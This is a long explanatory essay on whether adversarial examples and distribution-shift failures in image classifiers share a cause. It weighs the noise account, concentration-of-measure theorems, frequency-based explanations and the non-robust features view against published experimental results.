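# Do adversarial examples and distribution shift failures have a common cause?

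## Two kinds of failure and what a shared cause would mean

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "panda" or "airplane", to a picture. Its developers give a learning algorithm a large set of correctly labeled pictures, the training data, and the algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the classifier (its parameters) until the classifier's labels mostly match the correct ones. The developers then measure the test error, the share of wrong labels on pictures kept out of training.

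Image classifiers are usually tested on pictures from the same source, or distribution, as their training pictures. They have become very good at these tests, but they still fail in two ways. An attacker can change the model's label by altering a picture so slightly that no viewer would notice, and the altered picture is called an adversarial example. A model can also do badly on pictures from a different source without any attacker, which is called failure under distribution shift. If both failures have the same cause, fixing it should help with both. Otherwise, an engineer who makes a model hard to attack learns little about how well it will classify pictures taken in fog.

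To a classifier, a picture is a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, has pictures of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers each. Pictures from ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, usually become 150,528 numbers. Each picture is therefore a point in a space with that many dimensions, and the distance between two pictures can be measured. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) describes both failures in terms of the error set, which contains every point that the model gets wrong. Corruption robustness is the probability that a randomly corrupted picture falls outside the error set. Adversarial robustness is the probability that an ordinary picture lies further than some small distance from the nearest point of the set.

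Both measurements describe the same set, the model's errors. This understandably leads people to suspect a shared cause, but it doesn't establish one, because any two mistakes by the same model belong to its error set, whatever produced them.

### Adversarial examples, budgets and search

The best-known adversarial example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), in which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added a faint pattern to an ImageNet photograph of a panda. A network called GoogLeNet then changed its label from "panda" to "gibbon", as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) recounts. The pattern moved each colour value by 0.007 on the network's input scale, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

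Goodfellow and colleagues explain how tiny changes to a picture can have a large effect using a simple model that multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the picture has n values and the weights have average size m. An adversary who moves every value by ε in the direction its weight favours shifts the total by ε × m × n. This shift grows with n, even though no single value changes by more than ε. A random pattern of the same strength has almost no effect on average, because its changes tend to cancel. The large shift comes from choosing the direction of each change, which is why the definition of an adversarial example includes a deliberate search.

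The definition also needs a limit on the change, because otherwise replacing the panda with a gibbon would count as an adversarial example. This limit is called the perturbation budget, ε, and it is usually measured with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On CIFAR images the most common budget is 8/255 in ℓ∞, about 3% of the range from darkest to brightest. Changing all 3,072 values by this much gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74. An ℓ2 budget of 1.74 would allow that perturbation, but it would also allow changing only one pixel from black to white, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids. A robustness figure therefore applies only to the norm and ε used to measure it.

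Neither norm measures how similar two images look to a person. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses the ℓ∞ limit as a stand-in for visual similarity and leaves better measures to future work.

Their paper also made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard way to search. Training relies on a loss, a number that is high when the model is wrong. The gradient of the loss with respect to the picture gives, for each colour value, the direction of change that raises the loss. PGD starts from a random point within the budget and repeats one update:

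x(next) = Π[ x(now) + α · sign(gradient of the loss at x(now)) ]

Here α is a small step size, and the projection Π moves the picture back to the nearest allowed one whenever a step exceeds the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues' earlier fast gradient sign method took a single step of full size ε. Taking many small steps lets the search follow the loss as it curves.

PGD could get stuck at a point where the loss is well below its maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. The clustering is decent evidence for that but not proof, and a failed search never shows that no adversarial example exists. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving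 exponential misalignment* that accuracy against the best known attacks is an upper bound on true robustness, because a stronger attack may be found later.

Adversarial training puts the search inside the training process. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make the average worst-case loss small:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with δ inside the budget

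In this formula, x is a picture, y its correct label, L the loss and δ the perturbation. The inner maximisation is an attack, which PGD approximates. The outer minimisation trains the model on the perturbed pictures. In practice, developers replace each batch of pictures with attacked versions, update the parameters and repeat.

This training works up to a point. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attacks, and their network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, kept more than 89%. Salvatore and colleagues measured an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network at 94.78% accuracy on clean pictures and 0% under attack at 8/255. They judge that after a decade of work, networks are still far less robust than human vision.

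### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a much looser category than adversarial examples. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as any difference in the joint distribution of inputs and labels between training and later use. This means that some combinations of picture and label become more or less frequent. Many kinds of change can cause this, so it helps to separate three cases.

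**Random corruption** degrades a picture without changing its subject. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the usual test for it, ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption, including Gaussian noise, several kinds of blur, snow and fog, to ImageNet pictures at five levels of severity. The corruptions don't depend on the model being tested, and the score is an average over many of them, whereas an attack is fitted to one model and looks for the worst case. Performance on corrupted pictures can improve less than performance on clean ones. Between AlexNet, an early network, and the later ResNet-50, error on clean pictures fell from 43.5% to 23.9%, a little over half the original rate, but ResNet-50 still made about 77% as many errors as AlexNet on corrupted pictures.

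Under **natural shift**, the test images are unaltered photographs from a different place, camera or viewpoint than the training images. ObjectNet, for example, contains photographs of household objects taken in homes, with the objects at various rotations and seen from various viewpoints. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) reports that the accuracy of models trained on ImageNet falls by 40–45% on ObjectNet.

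The third kind is a shift that **breaks a spurious correlation**. Suppose nearly all the waterbirds in the training data appear over water and nearly all the landbirds over land. A model can then score well by using the background, but it will misclassify a landbird photographed over water. The bird's shape and plumage are core features, which determine the label in any picture. The background is a spurious feature, which correlates with the label in the training data but may not elsewhere. In Liu and colleagues' formulation, the probability of each label given the core feature is the same in every environment, but its probability given the spurious feature varies.

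Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, turned the example into a dataset, Waterbirds, by pasting bird photographs onto new backgrounds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. A standard network averaged 97.3% accuracy on test data but got 60.0% on its worst combination of bird and background. The problem also occurs in real data. Moayeri and colleagues cite pneumonia detectors that relied on hospital-specific markers and did poorly at other hospitals.

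These kinds of shift partly overlap. A household photograph taken from an odd angle often has an odd background too, and Moayeri and colleagues use ObjectNet partly to test reliance on backgrounds. But fog alters the pictures and not the link between a picture and its correct label, whereas moving the landbirds to the seaside alters the link between the background and the label. A property of the model might explain its errors in fog but not its errors about birds, so a claim that adversarial examples share a cause with "distribution shift" is incomplete unless it specifies which shift.

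### What a common cause has to predict

A correlation between the two failures would be weak evidence of a shared cause. If, across a hundred models, the ones that resist attack better also do better on foggy images, the reason may be that some models have more data or capacity and do better at everything. A claim of common cause goes further and holds that a particular property of the model or its training data produces both failures. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) make a broad claim of this type in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, where they describe many problems of deep learning as "different symptoms of the same underlying problem".

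If a single property of a model causes both failures, removing that property should repair both, and neither should appear in a model that lacks it. Both predictions can be tested by experiment.

The repair prediction applies only to repairs that remove the cause, and a repair can instead treat a symptom. A drug that lowers a fever without treating the infection leaves the rash in place, even though the infection caused both. Adversarial training could be similar. It penalises errors within a small perturbation budget, and a network might learn to avoid those errors while keeping whatever made it fragile. So when a repair for one failure does nothing for the other, separate causes and a superficial repair are both possible explanations. Researchers can only choose between them if they have an independent measure of the supposed cause.

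Moayeri and colleagues tested the idea that adversarial vulnerability comes from relying on spurious features. If so, networks that resist attack should rely on these features less. The researchers measured reliance on backgrounds and found that adversarially trained networks relied on them more. They reasonably caution that backgrounds may not be the spurious features that earlier authors blamed, which were mostly imperceptible.

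The prediction that neither failure appears without the cause is more demanding, and there is already evidence against its strict form for at least one candidate. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute adversarial vulnerability to non-robust features, patterns that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can reverse. In a footnote they allow for other causes and cite adversarial examples that Preetum Nakkiran constructed without exploiting any such feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these cases "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots of one particular set of model weights. If a failure has several sufficient causes, finding it without one of them refutes only the claim that this cause is the sole one. Experiments can still measure how much of each failure goes away when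 the proposed cause is removed.

There is also evidence that the two kinds of failure can occur separately when the shift is random noise. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites a proof that a network can be robust to random noise and still be vulnerable to adversarial attack. The proof shows that this is possible, but not whether it happens in trained networks.

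There are four positions on whether the two failures share a cause. According to the noise account, adversarial examples belong to the same set of errors that random noise reveals and are the ones closest to the original input. Ford and colleagues call the failures "two manifestations of the same underlying phenomenon". According to the feature account, both failures occur because models rely on features that predict the label in the training data but are unreliable, such as the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues in the adversarial case and backgrounds under distribution shift. According to the worst-case-shift account, an adversarial attack is a distribution shift, the most damaging one within a stated set. According to the separate-causes account, the failures arise from different properties of a model and engineers can repair them independently.

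Salvatore and colleagues propose a cause of adversarial examples that does not involve shifted data. In their account, a network confidently assigns such a large region of image space to each class that every image lies close to the regions of all the wrong classes. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, likewise find that adversarial examples get easier to construct as the number of input dimensions grows, though they leave open whether geometry or network architecture is responsible.

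Each of the first three accounts can be true while the others are false, though people often treat them as a single shared-cause view. A network could make no errors in Gaussian noise, leaving the noise account nothing to explain, and still label birds by their backgrounds. It could also rely heavily on a background that no perturbation of 8/255 would turn from sea into forest. The unreliable feature would then cause the failure under shift but play no part in the attack. The worst-case-shift account differs from these three because it describes what an attack is without explaining why the model fails. If the stated set contains every distribution that an adversary can reach by moving each picture within the budget, the strongest attack is the worst member of that set more or less by definition. Someone could therefore accept this account and still think the two failures have separate causes.

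## The case that adversarial examples follow from errors in random noise

Image classifiers unsurprisingly make mistakes when random noise is added to their pictures. Ford and colleagues used a classifier's error rate on noisy copies of a picture to estimate how far the picture should be from its nearest adversarial example. They found that real adversarial examples lie at roughly that distance. They conclude that adversarial examples are to be expected given the error rate in noise, and that no special defect is needed to explain them.

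A theorem supports the case for pictures that already contain noise. Attackers usually start from clean pictures, and for those the case depends on measurement.

### From an error rate to a distance

Gaussian noise adds an independent random number to each of the n colour values in a picture. The numbers follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Colour values run from 0 to 1 here, so noise with σ = 0.1 typically moves a value by about a tenth of the range. Let μ be the share of noisy copies of one picture that the model gets wrong. Ford and colleagues assume that the noise never changes the correct label.

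The argument starts with a linear model because its decision boundary (the surface where its label changes) is flat. Every point on the far side of the boundary is an error, so the error set is a half-space. Let d be the distance from the clean image to the boundary. The shortest path to the boundary is perpendicular to it, and a noisy copy is an error only if the noise moves the image at least d in that direction. Movement parallel to the boundary makes no difference.

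Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction. Its component along the perpendicular is therefore a single bell-curve number with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions the picture has. Write Φ(t) for the probability that a standard bell-curve number (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below t. The chance that the noise carries the picture over the boundary is then

μ = Φ(−d/σ)

and solving for the distance gives the half-space formula:

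d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

The minus sign makes the distance positive, since Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative for any error rate below one half.

Suppose a linear model gets 1% of the noisy copies of a picture wrong at σ = 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the nearest error lies 2.33σ, or about 0.23, from the clean picture. The squared length of the noise is the sum of n squares that average σ² each, so its length is close to σ√n, which is 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 picture with 3,072 values. A linear model that fails on 1% of random changes of about that size must also fail on some change of size 0.23, which is more than 20 times smaller. If the smaller change were spread evenly over the picture, it would move each value by about 0.004, roughly one step of an 8-bit image file.

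In three dimensions there would be nothing surprising, because a typical noisy point would lie only 0.17 from the clean one, closer than the nearest error.

The gap arises because nearly all of the noise's length lies in directions parallel to the boundary. Each extra dimension moves a typical noisy copy further from the clean picture but adds nothing to the component perpendicular to the boundary. Ford and colleagues also explain this with a sphere. Noisy copies lie close to the surface of a sphere of radius σ√n around the clean picture, and the flat boundary cuts off a cap whose share of the surface is μ. A plane that cuts off 1% of an ordinary globe's surface passes very near the pole, at 98% of the radius from the centre. On the sphere around a CIFAR-10 picture, the plane that cuts off 1% passes at about 4% of the radius from the centre. Most of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere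 lies close to its equator, so even a small cap extends almost to the equator.

This resembles Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of why small chosen changes have a larger effect than random ones. The half-space formula adds a prediction that researchers can check, since it gives the adversarial distance from the noise error rate alone.

The formula also implies that adversarial robustness requires a very low error rate in noise. Moving the nearest error from a distance of 0.23 to 0.5 would require the error rate at σ = 0.1 to fall from 1 in 100 to about 3 in 10 million. Ford and colleagues found it hard to train a network to classify pictures accurately in even modest noise. A network that they trained on CIFAR-10 pictures with noise of σ = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on its training pictures but 77.5% on new ones with the same noise. An ordinary network scores about 95% on clean pictures.

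### Measurements on neural networks

A neural network's decision boundary is not flat, so the formula may not hold for it. To test the formula, Ford and colleagues measured, for each test picture, the noise scale σ at which the network got 1% of noisy copies wrong and the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find within an ℓ2 distance of 1. For a linear model, the distance to the nearest error would be 2.33σ.

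They made this comparison for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks with ordinary training, for networks trained on noisy images, and for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. They divided the test images into groups of 50 and plotted each group's medians, most of which fell close to the line for a linear model. Noise training and adversarial training both increased the noise scale that a network could tolerate and the distance to the nearest error, but noise training had more effect on the noise scale and adversarial training had more effect on the distance.

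The adversarially trained network departed furthest from the line, and its errors lay further away than the formula predicts. This is a limited but real problem for the account, because if adversarial training only reduced errors in noise, the network should have moved along the line. Some of its added robustness to attack must have come from something else, such as a change in the shape of the boundary.

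Ford and colleagues also plotted the network's decision boundary on planes in image space. Each plane passed through a clean image, an error found by adding noise and an error found with PGD, and they coloured each point by the label the network gave it. In their main examples, the two errors lay in one connected region whose edge looked almost straight.

On the CIFAR-10 slice, with σ = 0.04, typical noisy copies lay 2.22 from the clean picture and PGD found an error at 0.159. Ford and colleagues give 0.081 as the distance from the half-space formula, but the error rate they print beside it, 0.21%, would give 0.115. A rate of 2.1% would give 0.081, so the printed rate may have a misplaced decimal point. With either rate, the network was somewhat harder to attack than expected from the formula. On the ImageNet slice through a picture of a panda, typical noisy copies lay about 31 away. The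 network labelled 0.1% of them "miniature poodle", for which the formula gives a distance of 0.246, and PGD found a poodle error at 0.189.

A prediction within a factor of two is good when the noise lies more than ten times further out. But the panda also shows that the method can be wrong. PGD had been searching for images labelled "miniature poodle". When the researchers let it search for any wrong label, it found "indri", a kind of lemur, at a distance of 0.024. A flat boundary that close would put about 38% of the noisy copies at that noise scale on the wrong side. So either the network mistook a large share of noisy pandas for lemurs, or its boundary was far from flat in that direction.

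How the boundary looks also depends on the choice of slice. In another CIFAR-10 slice, through a clean picture and two errors found by random noise, the boundary does not come near the clean picture. The slices that look like half-spaces contain a PGD error, so they include the direction in which the boundary is closest. The measurements over the whole test set are therefore stronger evidence than the drawings.

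Another experiment links the two kinds of error directly. At σ = 0.05, a CIFAR-10 network misclassified about 1.7% of the noisy copies of a picture. Ford and colleagues averaged many of these errors, which cancels the differences between noise samples and keeps what the errors have in common. The network still misclassified the averaged picture, which lay only 0.33 from the clean picture, while the typical noisy copy lay about 2.8 away. PGD found an error at 0.12, and the formula gives 0.11. The random errors around that picture therefore shared a component that pointed across a nearby part of the boundary, as the half-space model requires.

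These tests used a Wide ResNet and an Inception v3, both convolutional designs from the mid-2010s. The fit is evidence about networks of that kind, and the mathematics doesn't guarantee it for other architectures.

### Theorems about clean pictures

A proof would be stronger evidence than a fit, and several researchers had already tried to prove that a classifier of any architecture with some errors must have errors near most inputs. Their theorems use a property called concentration of measure. In a concentrated space, any set that contains a fair share of the probability lies close to almost every point. The error set contains a fair share, so almost every input has an error nearby.

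Gilmer, one of the researchers behind the noise account, worked with Metz and colleagues on a case in which every quantity is known (*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, 2018). The task was to tell which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, a point came from. A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. A search restricted to the spheres still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

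They proved that this had to happen. For any model with accuracy p on the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most on the order of Φ⁻¹(p)/√n. With a 1% error rate in 500 dimensions, that distance is at most about a tenth of the radius. The errors are furthest away when they form a single cap, which extends almost to the equator for the same reason as before. Networks of three different designs all came close to this limit, so on this dataset the errors can be pushed much further away only by making fewer of them.

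Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the result to every concentrated space. In such a space, slightly enlarging the set of inputs a model gets wrong makes it cover half the probability, and slightly enlarging it again makes it cover nearly all of it. An adversary can therefore raise a 1% error rate to nearly 100% with small changes to the inputs. The paper left open whether natural images form a concentrated space.

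The evidence suggests that images are not concentrated enough to explain the observed attacks. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a half-space, aligned with the direction in which MNIST digits vary most, that contains 1% of the digits and lies at an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59 from the others. An ordinary convolutional network with a slightly lower error rate, 0.7%, had errors at an average distance of 1.3. The geometry of the digits would therefore allow errors to lie about five times further away than the network's do. Digits vary mostly along about a hundred directions, whereas points on a sphere vary equally in all directions.

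Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, developed a general way to estimate from samples the limit that concentration places on robustness, and found that the best trained models fall far short of it. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, raised the estimate for CIFAR-10. They found that, with the common ℓ∞ perturbation budget of 8/255, concentration would still allow more than 93% adversarial robustness. An earlier estimate was about 82%, and Mądry and colleagues' network reached 46%.

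These estimates show that a suitable error set exists, but not that any training method could produce a classifier with it. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also presents evidence that the true limit depends on how the labels are arranged, which concentration alone ignores. But a gap this wide leaves most of the observed vulnerability unexplained. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, concludes that high-dimensional geometry alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples.

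### What the isoperimetric inequality proves

These theorems are hard to apply because nobody can write down the distribution of natural pictures. Ford and colleagues instead used the distribution of noisy copies of a single picture. That distribution is exactly Gaussian, so the classical Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies.

Take any error set E that the noise hits with probability μ, less than one half, and enlarge it to include every point within a distance r. The inequality gives a minimum for the probability that a noisy copy lands in the enlarged set:

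P(a noisy copy lies within r of an error) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + r/σ)

A half-space reaches this minimum exactly. The right-hand side equals one half when r = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ), so at least half of the noisy copies lie within that distance of an error. This is the distance in the half-space formula, but here it is an upper limit on the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error, and it holds for every model, linear or not.

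If a model gets 1% of noisy copies wrong at σ = 0.1, at least half of all the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error. No architecture or training method can change this while the error rate stays at 1%. Ford and colleagues ran PGD from 1,000 noisy copies of each test picture and found that the five networks they tested were already close to this limit. They attribute the gains of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network around noisy pictures mainly to its lower error rate in noise.

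The theorem applies to noisy copies, but an attacker normally starts from the clean picture. A model can therefore satisfy the theorem and still be very robust around the clean picture. For example, a model could give the right label at every point within 5.71 of a clean CIFAR-10 picture and the wrong label everywhere beyond. At σ = 0.1, about 1% of noisy copies fall outside that distance, so the model has the same error rate in noise as the linear model above. A typical noisy copy is 5.54 from the clean picture and so only about 0.17 from an error, which is consistent with the theorem. But the nearest error to the clean picture is 5.71 away, about 25 times further than the half-space formula gives.

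Nobody has trained a network with an error set like that, and measurements suggest that ordinary networks have nothing like it, but no proof rules it out. Ford and colleagues proved that errors in noise imply that noisy pictures have small adversarial perturbations. For clean pictures, they showed that the networks they tested have boundaries flat enough for the half-space formula to give a rough estimate. Turning a noise error rate into a guarantee about a clean picture requires a different kind of classifier, built by randomized smoothing, which labels a picture with the most common prediction over many noisy copies of it.

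Neither the theorem nor the measurements explain why a network makes errors in noise that a person would not make, so the noise account is incomplete as a claim about a common cause.

### Failed defences and the MNIST exception

If adversarial examples and errors in noise are linked, a defence that really moves errors farther from clean images should also reduce errors in noise. Ford and colleagues proposed accuracy in noise as a check on defences. Measuring it only requires running the model on noisy images, whereas finding the exact distance to the nearest error is computationally intractable for large networks.

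Several published defences for ImageNet, including JPEG compression, reducing the number of colour levels, and randomly resizing the picture, did not improve accuracy in Gaussian noise. Other researchers had already shown that these defences did not work. The defences left the errors in place but disrupted the gradients that PGD follows, so standard attacks failed to find the errors. Their inventors might have noticed the problem before publication if they had measured accuracy in noise.

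The test can also reject a defence that works. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network for MNIST resists attacks within its budget, including later attempts to break it. Ford and colleagues found that it did worse in noise than an ordinary network. In Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, the ordinary network scored 96.9% and the adversarially trained one 78.2%. With pepper noise, which blacks out random pixels, the scores were 81.4% and 27.5%. The adversarially trained network did better only when the pixels were shifted at random, scoring 93.2% against 89.5%.

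Their explanation is that the network had learned to apply a threshold to each pixel. MNIST digits are almost purely black and white. If a network treats every value below 0.5 as black and every value above as white, an ℓ∞ adversary with a budget below 0.5 cannot change how it treats a black pixel. Gaussian noise is unbounded, and at σ = 0.3 it would push about one black pixel in twenty over the threshold. The region where such a network is correct resembles a box around each digit, so the half-space formula does not apply to it. Ford and colleagues therefore treat MNIST as a special case.

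That is partly reasonable, since photographs don't consist of black and white pixels and the trick does not work on them. The network still shows that a model can be adversarially robust in one norm without being robust to noise. Any link between the two in photographs depends on the shape of the boundaries that networks happen to learn, and a training method that produced different shapes could break it.

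### Fog, contrast and frequency

The noise account fits the results for corruptions other than noise less well. Ford and colleagues tested their networks on CIFAR-10-C, which applies Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruptions to CIFAR-10. Adversarial training and training on mild noise each raised average accuracy from 76.3% to about 81%, mostly through gains on noise and blur. Both kinds of training made the network much less accurate on fog and on a corruption that reduces contrast. The accuracies below are percentages for the mildest and most severe levels of these two corruptions.

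| Training | Contrast, mildest | Contrast, most severe | Fog, mildest | Fog, most severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.7 | 85.7 | 94.9 | 76.6 |
| Adversarial | 86.7 | 55.3 | 86.8 | 44.2 |
| Gaussian noise, σ up to 0.1 | 90.5 | 19.4 | 91.5 | 38.0 |
| Gaussian noise, σ up to 0.4 | 76.5 | 18.0 | 78.9 | 24.0 |

The adversarially trained network was less accurate on clean pictures, at about 87%, and the mildest levels reduced its accuracy very little further. The drop at the severe levels was much larger than this initial gap. The networks trained on noise did even worse, with less than 20% accuracy on the most severe contrast change, where guessing would give 10%.

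Ford and colleagues acknowledged that the relationship is more complicated for corruptions other than noise, left it to future work, and recommended testing defences on a wide range of corruptions. The half-space formula covers only Gaussian noise, so this complication does not contradict it. The complication does weaken their broader suggestion that adversarial robustness and corruption robustness are nearly the same problem, because the training that reduced errors in noise increased errors in fog.

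Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues proposed an explanation in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019). Two of the colleagues, Gilmer and Cubuk, had also worked on the noise account. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the picture and make up its broad areas of light and colour, while high-frequency waves make up fine detail. Natural pictures have most of their energy in low frequencies. Gaussian noise has equal energy at all frequencies, so a larger share of its energy is in high ones. Blur mostly removes high frequencies, while fog and contrast changes mostly alter low ones.

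Yin and colleagues suggested that a network trained on noise or adversarial examples learns to ignore high frequencies and rely on low ones, so it handles noise and blur better but fails when fog disturbs the low frequencies. To test this, they added one wave pattern at a time, always at the same strength, to CIFAR-10 pictures and recorded the error rate for each frequency. An ordinary network was very sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and noise training made networks much more robust to high frequencies and slightly less robust to the lowest. When the researchers added noise only in a narrow low-frequency band, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either the adversarially trained or the noise-trained network.

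They also forced networks to depend on particular frequencies by filtering the input. When a CIFAR-10 network received only the lower frequencies, its accuracy fell from 90.0% to 81.9% on fog and from 82.3% to 69.2% on contrast, but rose from 72.7% to 89.3% on Gaussian blur. On ImageNet, a filter that removed the lowest frequencies had the opposite effect, raising accuracy on fog from 57.2% to 64.6% and lowering it on several kinds of blur. These experiments change which frequencies a network can use without training it on noise, so they support the explanation better than a correlation would.

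Yin and colleagues report a gap in this explanation. If reliance on low frequencies causes the trouble with fog, then training on low-frequency noise should help. They trained a network on noise with the same strength at each frequency as fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on fog fell from 96.1% to 90.9% at the mildest level and from 74.3% to 46.3% at the most severe. They suspect that networks can easily learn to ignore high frequencies, which carry little of a natural picture, but cannot do the same with low ones. Fog also has a structure that random noise of the same frequencies lacks, so matching the frequencies may not be enough.

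The trade-off between noise and fog can also be avoided. Yin and colleagues trained a network with AutoAugment, which applies a varied mixture of transformations to the training pictures, but they left out the brightness and contrast changes. The network was more accurate than the ordinary one on all but one of the corruption types. Accuracy rose from 90% to 95% on fog and from 82% to 95% on contrast, and it also improved on noise. Training can evidently reduce whatever makes networks fail in noise without harming them in fog, provided it does not simply teach them to discard fine detail.

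Adversarial examples can use low frequencies as well as high ones, although several failed defences, including JPEG compression, were designed on the assumption that they used only high ones. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, attacks on the ordinary network made changes with more high-frequency content than natural images have, but attacks on the adversarially trained network used mostly low frequencies. An adversary can exploit any frequencies to which the network is still sensitive. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, later found that the frequencies to which a network is most sensitive depend on the dataset, the training method and the architecture, so the pattern in Yin and colleagues' networks may not hold for others.

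### A later test with unlimited data

CIFAR-10 has a fixed number of training images, so it is hard to tell whether a network makes errors because of its geometry or because it has seen too little data. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, avoided this problem by using an artificial visual task whose correct answers they controlled and training networks on effectively unlimited data. The remaining errors on ordinary test images were close to the true boundary between classes, where people also struggle. Adversarial examples appeared almost everywhere, and many were obvious mistakes.

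Confining the attacks to the data manifold, the set of pictures that the task itself could have produced, cut adversarial errors by 90%. The remaining errors lay near the true boundary, like ordinary test errors. Training the network on pictures with Gaussian noise, without confining the attacks, had a similar effect.

The gain from noise training is what the noise account predicts, and it is much larger than the moderate gain Ford and colleagues saw on photographs. One likely reason is that a network with unlimited data can become nearly perfect in noise, which their CIFAR-10 networks never did. The experiment also shows why the account must rely on errors in noise rather than ordinary test errors. Ordinary errors were rare and occurred in hard cases, while adversarial errors lay all around the easy ones. On the two spheres, test error alone implied that almost every point had an error nearby,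 but in this task most adversarial errors were in pictures that the test could never have included.

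## The case that both failures come from unreliable but predictive features

Ilyas and colleagues offer an explanation for the errors in noise, which the noise account takes as given. Ordinary training pushes a classifier to use anything in a picture that predicts the label, whether or not a person could see it, so the classifier learns non-robust features along with the others. Random noise should disturb these faint patterns more than it disturbs the outline of a dog, so relying on them would explain both the errors in noise and the adversarial examples.

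The feature account extends this reasoning to distribution shift, where a pattern can stop predicting the label without any attacker.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, for example a measure of how furry the picture looks. They scale every feature to have mean zero and variance one over the data, and for simplicity they use two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is useful if its number tends to have the same sign as the label:

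average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

A feature is robustly useful if this still holds after an adversary has chosen the worst perturbation δ for each picture:

average of [ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0, with δ inside the budget

A non-robust feature is useful but has a negative worst-case average. On balance, then, the adversary can make it point to the wrong label.

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on unperturbed pictures, so only a feature's ability to predict the label matters. If ears and some invisible pattern predict "cat" equally well, nothing in this loss favors the ears. Adversarial training lowers the loss on perturbed pictures, where relying on a non-robust feature increases the loss.

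Whether a feature is robust depends on the norm and the perturbation budget, which people choose, so Ilyas and colleagues regard adversarial examples as a human phenomenon. They proved a version of this for data drawn from two Gaussian distributions. Distance in such data can be measured relative to how much the points vary, so that a step in a direction with little variation counts as large even when its Euclidean length is tiny. An ordinary classifier is vulnerable to the extent that this measure disagrees with Euclidean distance, and adversarial training produces a compromise between the two.

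### A worked case with 10,000 weak features

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built a small artificial problem simple enough to analyze exactly. With round numbers, it shows how one set of features can fail under both adversarial attack and distribution shift.

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has 10,000 features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0.04·y and standard deviation 1. The sign of a single feature matches the label only 51.6% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 features keeps the mean at 0.04·y but reduces the standard deviation to 1/√10,000, or 0.01. The mean is then four standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so the sign of the average matches the label about 99.997% of the time.

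Suppose an adversary can change every feature by up to 0.08, about a twelfth of its spread. Pushing each one against the label moves its mean from 0.04·y to −0.04·y, and the average of the features then gives the right label in about 0.003% of cases. Each feature's usefulness falls from about 0.04 to about −0.04 in the worst case, so all 10,000 are non-robust. After the attack, they have the same distribution as the features of the opposite class.

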